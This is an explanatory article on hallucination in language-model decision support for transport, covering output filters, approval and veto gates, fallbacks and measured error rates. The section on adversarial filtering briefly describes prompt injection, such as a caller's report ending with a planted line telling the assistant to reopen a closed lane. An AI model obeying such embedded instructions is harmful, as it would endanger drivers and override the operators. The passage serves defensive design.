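# Human approval and adversarial filtering against hallucinated outputs in safety-critical transport decision support

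## What are hallucinated outputs, approval gates and filters in transport decision support?

Transport decision support is software that proposes or informs operational decisions that a person or another system then makes. Control rooms have long used it for forecasts, optimised timetables and conflict alarms. Language models, a recent addition, can read an incident report or a weather bulletin and draft a detour, a signal plan or a notice to passengers. They can also produce hallucinations, which are plausible-sounding outputs that contradict the model's sources or have no support in them.

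Proposals for using such models where a mistake could hurt someone often include two safeguards. The first is automatic filtering. An input filter checks data and text before the model uses them, and an output filter checks the model's proposal before a person sees it or a system executes it. The second is an approval gate, which prevents a proposed action from taking effect until an authorised person accepts it. How much either safeguard can check depends on the time available. A flow planner may have hours to examine a proposal, while a controller facing a conflict has two minutes at most.

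### Who decides, and how fast

Air traffic flow management matches the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it from a Command Center in Virginia. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* lists measures that include reroutes, ground stops that hold aircraft at their departure airports, and ground delay programs that assign later departure times. Under the FAA's *Section 21. Operations Plan*, a planning team draws up the day's plan with airline planners, weather forecasters and regional control centres, and the national operations manager directs the facilities that carry it out. The team holds a webinar at 7:15 in the morning and then every two hours, and it prepares a separate plan for the next day, so a doubtful reroute can often wait for a second opinion. Airline dispatchers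 plan and support flights alongside the pilots, and airlines can decline reroutes from SMART, the FAA's new predictive planning tool, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

Controllers have less time to act. They keep aircraft apart mainly by radio, and *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes this standardised talk between people as the backbone of the system. When two aircraft converge, a conventional algorithm uses surveillance tracks to send the controller a short-term conflict alert. These alerts come up to two minutes ahead, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research. In that time the controller has to judge whether the alert is real, choose a turn or a climb, radio the instruction to the pilot, and hear it read back.

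In road traffic management centres, operators choose detours and the messages shown on road signs, while an incident commander directs the response to a crash. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of road, transit and freight applications, describes tickets, crash narratives, camera observations and field reports that may all arrive within a short time. The operator has no timetable to meet, but the traffic queue grows while she reads.

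Traffic signal control involves two decisions made at very different speeds. An engineer adopts a timing plan well in advance, and the controller at the junction then steps through its phases, which are sets of movements that have green together. One simulated system in the survey by Li and colleagues had to work within a phase window of 13 seconds. A person has time to study the plan but could hardly approve each phase.

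In rail, a dispatcher or signaller decides which train goes first through a junction. They may have an hour or more to rework the service after a line closure, but only minutes when a train is already approaching the junction. The interlocking, safety equipment that prevents conflicting routes from being set, limits the damage a wrong choice can do. Rail and bus operators also publish timetables, live feeds and disruption alerts. An error in this data can strand passengers even if it doesn't affect train movements. Before staff or riders use a model's advice on such data, Li and colleagues want a check that the connections exist, the alert is still valid, the route suits the passenger's accessibility needs and someone has authorised publication. In freight, a fleet planner makes the decision and has to know whether the actual vehicles can complete the proposed routes in the time allowed.

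### A motorway control centre (invented)

In an invented example, a patrol officer files a ticket at 07:40 reporting that an overturned lorry is blocking all lanes of the northbound carriageway between junctions 11 and 12. The control centre's assistant, a language model with access to incident tickets and a road map, drafts a detour and sign messages. The draft places the lorry on the southbound carriageway. It routes southbound drivers off at junction 12 and along a local road across Mill Bridge, which it lists as open. Engineers closed the bridge the evening before and the closure is in the centre's register, but the assistant has no access to it.

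If this draft takes effect, southbound drivers will leave a clear motorway for a closed bridge, and northbound drivers will get no warning before they come up behind the lorry.

### Contradicted, unsupported, or merely wrong

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into two kinds, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still uses the division. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Describing the lorry as southbound is an intrinsic hallucination because the ticket lists it as northbound. Describing the bridge as open is extrinsic because neither the ticket nor the map shows its state that morning.

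Extrinsic content can be true. The sentence about Mill Bridge would have been correct on most mornings, though still unsupported. An operator who sees only the draft cannot tell that it is wrong this morning.

Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination therefore depends on what it is compared with, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, build their definition on that point. Anyone who tests a model has to state three things, they argue. There is a reference world model, which fixes what is true for the task; a view, which is the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy, which settles which source wins when two disagree. A truth function T then marks each claim as true, false or unknown. For an input x and an output y containing the set of claims C(y), the output hallucinates if and only if

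T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

If the reference consists only of the ticket and the map, the claim about the carriageway is false and the claim about the bridge is unknown, so only the carriageway claim counts as a hallucination. If the reference also includes the register of closures, both claims are false. If the map marks Mill Bridge as a through route, the verdict depends on the centre's conflict policy, which has to state that the register overrides the map. Error rates are therefore hard to compare when they were measured against different references.

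This definition is narrower than the common one, which also counts unsupported claims. The wider definition is safer for a control room because nobody should post a claim about a bridge on a road sign without evidence of the bridge's state.

Models can also hallucinate actions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of models that operate software, gives the example of a click on a specific button identifier. In the control centre, the equivalent would be a command to a sign that does not exist.

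Liu and colleagues distinguish planning errors from hallucinated outputs. Suppose the assistant identifies the correct carriageway and picks an open bridge, but sends heavy lorries past a primary school at half past eight. Checking the draft against its sources would not catch this error, because the plan is bad even though its facts are correct.

Forecasting errors differ from hallucinations. A predictive optimiser takes in numbers such as demand, weather and capacity, and returns more numbers or a choice among permitted routes. SMART is one such system, which FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes as predictive AI for planning hours, days or weeks ahead. If a thunderstorm drifts north of its forecast track, the recommended reroute turns out wrong, but this kind of optimiser writes no text in which it could invent a runway or a bridge. Engineers find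 its errors by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If a language model explains the optimiser's result, however, it may invent the explanation even when the route is sound.

### From ticket to road sign

In the control centre, the officer's ticket first goes through the input filter, which holds back tickets with missing fields, drops camera readings that are too old, and flags text that looks like an instruction to the software. Li and colleagues point out that an observation with the wrong timestamp or an uncertain location can be linked to the wrong traffic situation.

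The model then drafts the plan. Many systems add a retrieval step. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request, adds them to the request, and has the model generate its answer from both. Without retrieval, the model relies on what it absorbed in training, which may be out of date. Retrieval from the register would have shown the assistant that Mill Bridge was closed, but the draft could still have been wrong, since models sometimes misread retrieved passages.

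Next, the output filter compares the draft with data the model did not write. Li and colleagues propose checking locations and directions against geographic information systems and roadway identifiers, because a mistake there sends the response to the wrong stretch of road. In the example, checking the ticket's direction field exposes the wrong carriageway, and checking the register exposes the error about the bridge. A filter with access only to the ticket and the map could at most mark the bridge as unsupported.

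Outputs that pass the filter go to the approval gate, where an operator accepts, edits or rejects them. The operator can look at a camera or call the patrol officer to get evidence the software didn't have. But operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to miss what the automation does not flag.

The signs change only after she accepts the draft. If she rejects it, or if it arrives late or malformed, a fallback takes over, which is an approved action or controller kept ready for such cases. Here, the fallback is a stored plan for a northbound closure.

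A false ticket can pass through every step. If the officer had typed "southbound" by mistake, the draft would match its source and there would be no hallucination to find. Only a second source, such as a camera or another caller, would reveal the mistake.

### Two senses of adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering of inputs means screening them for content that someone has planted or distorted. Li and colleagues warn of instructions embedded in incident reports or web pages, which a model may treat as if the operator had issued them. For example, a malicious caller might end a report with a line telling the assistant to reopen a closed lane.

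Applied to outputs, adversarial filtering means testing a draft by trying to refute it. The check can be a second model told to find faults, or several models that revise one another's answers, an approach close to the one in *Hallucination Mitigation using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (2025). Such a check might have caught the error about the overturned lorry, whereas screening for planted text would not have, because the ticket was genuine and the mistake was the model's.

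Authors use the term "adversarial filtering" loosely. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) reports an "adversarial filter audit", which attacks a hallucination filter by planting false facts in a small grid game to see whether the filter rejects them. People who build test sets for models use the term to mean discarding questions that models answer too easily. Anyone buying a product with "adversarial filtering" has to find out which check the supplier means.

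### Counting what a safeguard stops

The catch rate of a filter or a person is the share of wrong proposals stopped, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct proposals stopped. Suppose the invented assistant drafts 200 plans in a month, of which 10 are wrong. The output filter stops 6 of the wrong plans and 19 of the 190 correct ones, which gives a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The operator then sees the remaining 175 plans, of which 4 are wrong. She rejects 5 plans, only 1 of which is wrong.

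Her acceptance rate, the share of all proposals, right or wrong, that she approves, is 170 out of 175, or 97%. Her catch rate is 25%. A manager who saw only the 97% could not tell whether the drafts were good or the checking was poor. Three wrong plans reach the road. The residual risk, the harm still expected after all safeguards have acted, depends on what those plans do as much as on their number.

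### Advice, approval and veto

The arrangements for sharing a decision between software and a person differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

Software that only advises leaves the action to the person. The motorway assistant would show its draft, and the operator would set the signs herself. Alaska Airlines gives its dispatchers' software this role; Bret Peyton of the airline called it "a decision-making aid" in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes some language models in air traffic research that have a similarly narrow role, filtering or ranking options from a conventional solver, and others that issue control commands directly in simulation. Nie, Sun and Ma (2025) similarly distinguish a "decision guider" from a "decision maker" in *Exploring the Roles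 of Large Language Models in Reshaping Transportation Systems*.

Software that needs approval prepares a complete action but doesn't carry it out until an operator agrees. For example, it might prepare new settings for every sign on a road, which would change only when the operator clicked to approve them. Traffic-R1, a language model for signal control, ran this way in a six-week pilot at ten junctions, where experts had to approve its routine plans. Li and colleagues describe its adjustments during incidents only as "supervised", which could mean approval beforehand or the power to step in afterwards.

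Under a veto rule, software announces an action, waits for a set period and goes ahead if nobody objects. If the motorway operator has 60 seconds to veto and spends all of them on the phone to the ambulance service, the southbound signs light up. Under an approval rule, the same distraction would leave them dark, and northbound drivers would go without a warning for another minute. Both rules can be called human oversight, so a system's description has to state which rule applies to each action.

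Before any of this, an operator can run a system in shadow operation, where it processes live data but its proposals have no effect. Li and colleagues place this step after replay of recorded data and stress tests in simulation, and before supervised use within set limits.

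## How often do language models give wrong transport advice?

Almost all published error rates come from tests on recorded or simulated data. Li and colleagues sorted 127 reports on language models in road and transit operations by type of evidence. In 97, researchers measured a model offline or in simulation against a defined reference. Another 26 demonstrated a system without such a measurement, three described a design, and one covered a live pilot. The rates below therefore apply to test questions, and they vary widely with the task, the model and what the testers counted as wrong.

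### A language model in the controller's seat

For *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari and colleagues transcribed the radio traffic of one sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. A small Cessna left Palo Alto, passed San Francisco and Oakland, and returned. The transcript has 36 turns, each with a call from the pilot and the controller's reply. A language model took the controller's role and answered the pilot's real calls one at a time, given the conversation so far.

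The researchers tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The open-weight models had roughly 7 to 47 billion parameters. Each model ran with five prompts, with and without a worked example (the transcript of a second flight), and with two kinds of conversation history. The history contained either the model's own earlier replies, as it would in service, or the real controller's words in their place. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

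A newer model, GPT-5.5, acted as judge and scored replies from 1 (unusable) to 5 (safe and correct) on seven criteria. It saw the real controller's reply as one correct example, so a different but valid instruction could still score well. Averaged over the nine models, replies scored about 4.1 for both callsigns and conciseness, but about 2.1 for operational correctness, meaning whether the instruction was right for that moment. The commercial models averaged 2.71 on correctness and the open-weight models 1.74. GPT-5.4 did best, with 2.86. Among the open-weight models, larger models did not consistently do better. The largest, Mixtral-8x7B, did worst, often writing commentary instead of a transmission.

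Late in the flight, when the pilot was still in the air and announced a full-stop landing, Gemma-2-9B replied with the right callsign but wrongly told the aircraft to "taxi to the run-up via zulu". The same words appear in the first controller reply of the second flight, so the model may have copied them from the worked example. At the same point, Qwen2.5-14B sent the pilot to a ground frequency that, according to the judge, the model had invented.

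Ghazanfari and colleagues estimate that the models failed to give the right instruction about half the time, though the average score of 2.1 is not itself an error rate. Two features of the scoring make the estimate uncertain. The judge scored only the 25 replies closest to the real controller's wording for each combination of model, prompt, example and history, or 4,500 in all, which favours the models. The judge was also stricter than a human expert who re-scored 180 of those replies, giving them 2.89 for correctness compared with the expert's 3.79. The expert could see the judge's scores while rating, and there was no second expert for comparison. Both raters still scored correctness lower than every other criterion.

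In the published examples, the judge and the expert disagreed most sharply about a response to a pilot looking for a helicopter. Gemma-2-9B gave an altitude limit and mentioned traffic inbound to "runway 31 left". The judge gave the response 1 for correctness because the runway traffic was made up, but the expert gave it 5 on every criterion. The judge may have been too harsh, or the expert may have overlooked the invented traffic because the sentence was well formed.

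### Why the longest script did worst

The first of the five prompts tells the model that it is a controller and should be concise. The second adds the airport and local conditions, and the third adds priorities such as safety before traffic flow. For the fourth, a pilot identified errors in earlier outputs, and the researchers wrote strict rules based on them, with a list of permitted radio frequencies. The fifth adds a script that pairs the pilot's expected calls with required replies.

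More guidance in the prompt did not bring the models' responses closer to the real controller's. The researchers measured similarity with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when two texts share more words in the same order. When models had the worked example and their own history, the first three prompts each scored about 0.24, the fourth scored 0.216, and the fifth scored 0.159.

Under the fifth prompt, models tended to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each "Roger" stayed in the conversation history and made another more likely. Similarity fell within the first ten turns and never recovered. When the researchers put the real controller's replies into the history, the fifth prompt's score rose from 0.159 to 0.224, and all nine models improved. The same change made no difference under the first prompt. Early errors therefore lowered scores mainly when the prompt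 had led models to repeat themselves.

The script is partly to blame. Of its 31 prescribed replies, 15 are just "Roger." At turn 24, the pilot confirms an altitude limit, and the real controller then ends radar service and hands the aircraft over to Hayward tower. A model working from its own history answered "Roger" and omitted the handover. The researchers attribute this to the loop, but the script prescribes the same answer to that call. When given the real history, the model departed from the script and gave the correct handover and frequency.

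Accurate history also lowered the score for freedom from hallucination, from 2.9 to 2.4. Real controllers read out winds and pressure settings, and models given such figures produced more of them, with invented values. The worked example brought the wording of eight of the nine models closer to the real controller's but did not measurably raise the judge's overall score.

### What one flight leaves open

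All of these results come from one flight in one airspace, and the models had no radar, live weather or view of the runways. Near Hayward, the pilot asks for "the option", a clearance that allows either a landing or a practice approach. The real controller advises against it because there are flocks of birds on both runways. No model could have known about the birds from the conversation, and the script in the fifth prompt prescribes a clearance. Part of the low correctness score is therefore due to missing information. A model connected to live traffic data might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

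The pilot's side of the conversation was also fixed. A real pilot told to taxi while airborne would question the instruction, and the controller would have to sort out the confusion. The researchers think the fixed transcript makes early errors look less serious than they would be in operation.

Other aviation tests from 2026 report better results on different tasks. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite FRAMe, a flight planner that gives a language model a memory of earlier plans and a second model as coach. It reached up to 93.8% validity across four models. They also cite a test in which models used radio calls, weather reports, aircraft tracks and charts to tell normal situations from dangerous ones around airports without a control tower. The models scored above 0.85 on F1, which combines missed dangers and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. At a busy airfield, that score would still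 mean many missed dangers or false alarms.

### Database queries, routes and timetables

Road and transit tests make it easier to tell correct answers from ones that only look complete. A database query can run but fetch the wrong data, and a well-written itinerary can include a train that doesn't stop where it should.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Performance GPT (TP-GPT)*, wrote 50 questions a traffic analyst might ask, such as whether to use the carpool lane on a Seattle freeway now. To answer, a model had to query a database fed by more than 8,000 road detectors and explain the result. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of 2023, answered 22 questions flawlessly. In 15 cases the query failed to run, which an analyst would notice at once. In the other 13 it ran but did not properly answer the question, so an analyst who can't read database code would get a plausible figure and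 no error message.

The researchers' own system, TP-GPT, uses GPT-4 with a tailored prompt, example queries and several cooperating copies of the model, one of which checks the queries. It gave 40 flawless answers, 7 imperfect ones and 3 that failed to run. Without the tailored prompt, its share of flawless answers fell from 80% to 26%. That prompt described the database tables and defined local traffic measures, which the model could not otherwise have known, while the longest air traffic prompt mostly restricted what the model could say. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues wrote both the system and the test questions, so the system would probably score lower at an agency with a different database.

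*TraveLLM* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), another early test, looked at subway disruptions. It gave three models subway maps and nine trips to plan, eight in New York and one in Washington, most with an area to avoid. GPT-4 produced a connected route for seven trips and avoided the area in seven. Claude 3 Opus produced five connected routes and avoided the area in six, while Gemini Pro 1.0 produced one and avoided the area in two. Gemini's routes had the fewest changes, averaging three against GPT-4's four, so a passenger who wanted fewer changes might have preferred routes that did not exist.

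The system also used a second copy of GPT-4 to summarise each route. In one scenario, the first copy correctly planned a trip through Times Square, because the reported attack was at a different station. The second copy treated this route as a mistake and substituted another. All three models in that test are now several generations old.

*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on real, mostly spoken requests to Amap, a Chinese navigation service. The models could call map and routing functions, so they did not have to recall roads from training. The researchers stored the map service's responses in advance so that every model had the same traffic conditions. They also removed ambiguous requests, which a live service would have to handle. The models coped with simple lookups and ordinary routes but struggled when the user added a condition, such as avoiding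 tolls or a particular road.

Li and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, alternating between reasoning and map calls, answered 84.38% of 7,098 such requests and gave a valid final plan for 69.09% of the 7,098. If every valid plan was among the delivered answers, about 18% of those answers were wrong. The table applies the same arithmetic to the database questions.

| Task | System | Answers returned | Answers correct | Wrong share of returned answers |
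|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic database questions | GPT-4 Turbo | 70% | 44% | 37% |
| Traffic database questions | TP-GPT | 94% | 80% | 15% |
| Route requests | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84% | 69% | 18% |

Other results in the survey vary as much. On 100 questions about published transit timetables, GPT-4o answered 74% correctly, and 90% when given examples and feedback from failed attempts. A system that writes programs to solve difficult fleet-routing problems succeeded on 46.80% of them, compared with 15.20% for a general-purpose method. In one test, road warnings generated from camera images followed the required format well but often had the wrong lane status. For seven-day travel itineraries, extra guidance raised GPT-4o's meal-planning score from 0.61 to 0.80, but the share of itineraries that met every requirement stayed at zero.

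Transit systems are difficult to compare. *ChatPlanner* (2026), a framework for personalised transit routing, reports that researchers in 2024 had no benchmark model against which to test language models on this task.

### Can hallucination be removed altogether?

Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue mathematically in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model can be free of them.

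They work in a simplified world where every input string s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). A language model in this world is a program that answers every input and learns f only from examples of inputs paired with their correct answers. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one input wrongly. Any wrong answer counts, so this definition is broader than the usual ones.

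The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. Number all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and number all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define the correct answers by

f(sᵢ) = Δ(hᵢ(sᵢ)),

where Δ is any rule that turns a string into a different string. Model h₀ is now wrong about s₀, h₁ is wrong about s₁, and the same holds all the way down the list. If f(sᵢ) has to differ from the answers of every model up to hᵢ, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The family can also consist of a single model at its various stages of training, so the result covers any model that a computer can run. It follows that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work.

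The argument has less bearing on a control room than its title suggests. Xu and colleagues construct f to contradict the models, and it has no connection to a road map or a train timetable. A register of closed bridges is a finite list, and ordinary software can look up its entries exactly. Infinitely many wrong answers can still be a tiny fraction of all answers, so the theorem gives no error rate. Xu and colleagues mention parallel work by Kalai and Vempala that does give a minimum rate, for models whose stated probabilities match how often they are right. They also acknowledge that their argument does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, which surely include telling an airborne Cessna to taxi.

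The diagonal construction applies only partly to a model that may decline to answer. If the model always says "I don't know", it never hallucinates, but it is useless to an operator. It can refuse any number of questions, but the construction applies to any answer it gives to a question outside its training data.

Tools are another partial remedy. The theorem for individual models assumes that the model learns about f only from training examples. A model that can query a closure register or a route planner gets information from elsewhere, and Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem then no longer applies. Such a model can still fail, as the models in MobilityBench did when they produced invalid routes despite having map tools.

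Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as programmed constraints, external knowledge and human control. The measured error rates support this advice better than the theorem does, because the theorem would also hold for a model that failed once in a billion answers.

### What the rates mean for filters and reviewers

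In the hypothetical motorway control centre, 10 of the 200 drafts in a month were wrong. If its assistant failed as often as the delivered answers in MobilityBench, about 36 would be wrong. An output filter that still caught 60% of them would leave about 14 wrong drafts for the operator to find, instead of 4. Planning a motorway detour differs from answering a navigation request, so the real number could be well above or below this.

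Many of the errors would also pass a format check. The faulty database queries ran, the taxi instruction had the right callsign, and the road warnings followed their standard. Comparing a text's general meaning with that of a correct example works little better. In the air traffic test, a common measure of similarity in meaning correlated at only 0.09 with the judge's scores, because almost everything controllers say is similar. A filter has to check the specific frequency, carriageway or connection against data the model did not write.

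The person who approves the model's output needs that data too. Ghazanfari and colleagues argue that listeners use fluency to decide how closely to check what they hear. This would make a fluent wrong instruction especially dangerous, but they did not test the idea on working controllers.

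## What do fixed rules and feasibility checks catch?

A fixed-rule filter is an ordinary program that always gives the same verdict for the same draft and data. The simplest kind checks that a message has all its fields, and the most demanding tests every item in a railway database against rules written in formal logic. Because each kind always catches certain hallucinations and misses others, engineers can work out its gaps in advance, which is much harder to do for a review by a second language model.

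### Right form, wrong lane

A format check compares an output with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message must have and the type of value each one takes. It rejects a paragraph of commentary when the software needs a signal phase, but it accepts any false value of the right type.

Tong, Solmaz and colleagues (2025) measured that gap in *Multi-Agent AI Framework for Road Situation Detection and C-ITS Message Generation*. Their system checks a motorway camera image for hazards and composes a standard European warning for roadside transmitters to send to connected vehicles. They tested two Google models on 103 images from videos of Chinese highways. Every message from both models followed the schema, but Gemini 2.0 Flash got the lane status (which lanes are open) right in only 47.57% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 44.66%. They got the cause of the hazard right in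 77.67% and 70.87% of cases, respectively. Neither model missed a hazard, but their precision scores imply that 2.0 Flash produced 4 false warnings and 2.5 Flash produced 10.

The models may have identified lane status more accurately than reported. A warning encodes lane status as a string of bits, one per lane. The published prompt defined 0 as open and 1 as closed, while the description of the evaluation gives the opposite code. If the researchers used both codes, they marked correct readings as wrong, but the discrepancy may only be a misprint. Tong and colleagues write that they scored lane status only where the model reported a hazard, but the percentages fit a count over all 103 images, so the accuracy of the warnings alone is uncertain. A format check couldn't have exposed reversed codes, because "01" and "10" are both valid strings. If a transmitter and a vehicle used opposite codes,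 a correctly formatted message would direct the driver into the closed lane.

### Lists of permitted values

A filter can use a list of permitted values to reject invented ones. In the air traffic test, a list of the airport's radio frequencies could have stopped the invented ground frequency. A list of permitted instructions would not have stopped the instruction to taxi while airborne, because taxiing is a permitted instruction and the error was in its timing.

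Lists are harder to apply to free text. Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026), in *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models*, built a system that reads police accounts of crashes and recommends safety treatments for a junction, such as a separate green arrow for left turns. This is planning work, with no signal waiting for an answer. The system keeps a standard list of treatments and narrows it to those associated with similar junctions. It then turns each recommendation ĉ into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and compares it with the embedding of every permitted treatment c. A recommendation survives only if

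max sim(ĉ, c) ≥ 0.80,

where sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The system replaces the wording of a surviving recommendation with the closest entry on the list and deletes the rest.

In tests on data from 115 Florida junctions, the system recommended an average of 3.91 treatments per junction, of which 3.14 matched the reference set. About one in five recommendations therefore passed the list but was not among the treatments the researchers had chosen for that junction. Some of these may be defensible, since engineers can disagree about which treatments are suitable. Uddin and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, but not the similarity threshold, so their results can't show how many invented treatments it stopped or whether 0.80 is a good value.

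With approximate matching, two recommendations about left-turn arrows could score as similar even if one adds the arrow and the other removes it, and the filter would then rewrite one as the other. The filter may also discard a sound treatment before an engineer sees it, because no similar junction has used it. For identifiers, the filter should reject anything that isn't an exact match, because the valid number closest to a nonexistent road sign number belongs to a different sign.

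### One proposal at a signalised junction

Numerical limits exclude values that are too large, too small or too early. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) combines such limits with a schema and a fallback in a design for a four-arm junction. A green light must last 10 to 45 seconds, and a yellow light exactly 3.

In Shi's worked example, north–south traffic has had green for 25 seconds. There are 16 vehicles queueing on the northern approach and 18 on the southern, against 8 and 7 on the eastern and western ones. A forecasting network of a type called LSTM uses the last two minutes of readings to predict the next minute, and expects the two longer queues to reach 24 and 27. A predictive controller, which contains no language model, then scores each possible phase a by the forecasts for the lanes it serves:

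D(a) = Σ (α × queue + β × waiting time + γ × occupancy).

The weights α, β and γ set how much each forecast counts. The controller picks the phase with the highest score as the candidate action, which here is extending the north–south green.

The language model receives the readings, the forecasts, the candidate and the limits in one structured message. To save time, the software calls the model only when queues or waiting times jump, or when the two best phases have nearly equal scores. The model must reply in fixed fields that include an action, a duration, a diagnosis and an explanation. In the example, it accepts the candidate and recommends 10 more seconds.

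The software first checks the reply against the schema. If the reply fails, the software uses the candidate action instead. If it passes, the safety filter applies the limits. Here the 10-second extension raises the total from 25 to 35 seconds, so the filter allows it. A 30-second extension would have raised the total to 55, so the filter would have cut the extension to 20. Shi's filter can also reject a recommendation that breaks a limit and use the candidate action instead. While a pedestrian is waiting to cross, it blocks any phase skip that would violate the crossing requirements.

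Suppose instead that the model misreads the message, places the long queues on the east–west road and recommends switching. The green has lasted longer than the minimum and a yellow will follow, so the switch is legal and the filter passes it. As a result, 34 vehicles wait needlessly at a red light. The limits prevent the most dangerous errors by keeping the signal lawful, but they do not ensure that the timing is sensible.

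The reply also has a field called "safety_check", which the model fills with a sentence such as "No constraint violation detected." The model generates that sentence like the rest of the reply, so the filter has to do its own arithmetic whatever the field contains. Cutting an excessive duration is also a doubtful repair. If the model outputs a 30-second extension when only 20 seconds remain, it may have misread the clock or the limit, and shortening the extension would not correct that error. Returning to the candidate would be more cautious.

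Shi reports no usable measurement of how well this works. The results section describes its figures as illustrative, to be replaced by real simulation output. The design is clearly specified, but the claims of shorter queues and zero violations are still untested.

### A fallback can share the fault

*iLLM-TSC* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges the two controllers in a similar order. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation) chooses a phase every five seconds. A language model then reviews the choice using information the controller was not trained to use, such as an approaching ambulance, and changes the phase if the choice seems unreasonable.

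Li and colleagues describe a fallback that gives the model up to three attempts to produce a reply the software can read. If all three fail, the software carries out the controller's original choice. Shi's software allows only one attempt. Extra attempts let the model correct trivial formatting faults, but all three must finish before the next phase decision. Li and colleagues note that the rule covers only malformed output. They want separate tests of whether the chosen phase and its timing are feasible, and of what happens when a reply misses its deadline.

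In simulations with poor communications, the combined system reduced average waiting time by 17.5% compared with traditional reinforcement learning methods. That figure includes the effect of the model's corrections, so it doesn't measure the effect of the fallback alone.

The way Pang and colleagues simulate poor communications shows a difficulty with their fallback. Each reading x reaches the controller as

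x + βη with probability 1 − p, or 0 with probability p,

where η is random noise, β sets its size and p is the share of data lost in transmission. A lost reading therefore looks like an empty road. If the sensors on a crowded approach drop out, the controller may leave that approach at red, and the language model is there to notice. If the model's three replies are unreadable at that moment, the software carries out the very choice that needed correcting.

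A fallback protects against a failure only if the same failure doesn't affect it. A fixed-time plan that uses no sensor data would be less efficient on an ordinary day but would keep working when the readings were lost. Shi's fallback, which always picks the phase with the highest forecast demand, could extend a green that has already lasted 45 seconds, so the limits have to apply to the fallback's choice as well as to the model's recommendation.

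### Looking it up and running it

Checking whether a lane is open this morning requires a record outside the draft. A lookup takes an identifier from the draft, such as a bridge number, finds it in a database of roads or equipment, and compares the draft's claim with the entry. It rejects invented assets and claims that contradict the record. A claim that the record doesn't cover will pass unless the filter treats a missing entry as a reason to stop. If the record is out of date, the filter can accept a detour over a bridge that closed an hour ago or reject one over a bridge that has just reopened.

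A model can also use a database by writing a query for ordinary software to run. TransitGPT does this for published transit timetables. When the code fails, the system returns the error message to the model, which may try again a limited number of times. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o rose from 74% to 90% on timetable questions with this feedback and worked examples together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

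An error message can expose a column or function that the model made up, but not a mistake in code that runs, such as counting Sunday's buses instead of Monday's. Error messages also couldn't catch the imperfect answers from Seattle traffic queries that ran. The TransitGPT test used static timetables, so even an answer that matched the timetable could send a passenger to a train cancelled that morning.

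### Can the whole plan work?

A delivery plan can use only real roads and still be impossible if the van is too small or the customer's gate closes before the van arrives. A feasibility check tests a complete plan against all the stated constraints at once. Some checkers only accept or reject a plan, while a solver searches for one that meets the constraints.

ARS, the fleet-routing system in the survey by Li and colleagues, validates the routes that each generated program produces. It succeeded on 46.80% of difficult problems, compared with 15.20% for a general-purpose method. A program counted as successful only if its routes were valid. These figures compare two whole methods, so they do not show how much the checking alone contributed.

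More than half of the ARS programs still failed. This matters less for safety than it seems if the check is sound, because a dispatcher who learns that a plan is invalid can plan the routes another way. But validation doesn't show that a route is good. Li and colleagues list route quality as unresolved and note that conventional solvers can be much faster on standard problems.

The model can also get the constraints wrong. Suppose a customer wants delivery before noon and the model writes the limit as two o'clock. A checker that reads the limit from the model's program will accept a van that arrives at half past one, while one that reads it from the original order will reject it. Like lookups, feasibility checks therefore need a source that the model did not write.

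Engineers can also leave the physically constrained part of a task to software other than the language model. In *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026), language models edit traffic scenarios for testing self-driving software. The model changes a vehicle's route or behaviour, and a traffic simulator works out how the vehicles then move. At least 94% of the edits were physically valid, compared with 31% for an earlier system. Of 200 requests for new scenarios, 193 produced one that ran, compared with 144 for an earlier tool. But the scenarios contained only 92–96% of the cities, roads and vehicles requested, so some that ran were probably missing something the user had asked for. These are test scenarios, not operational plans, but the same division of work would suit a detour planner in which the model names a destination and routing software finds the route.

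### Railway data and formal rules

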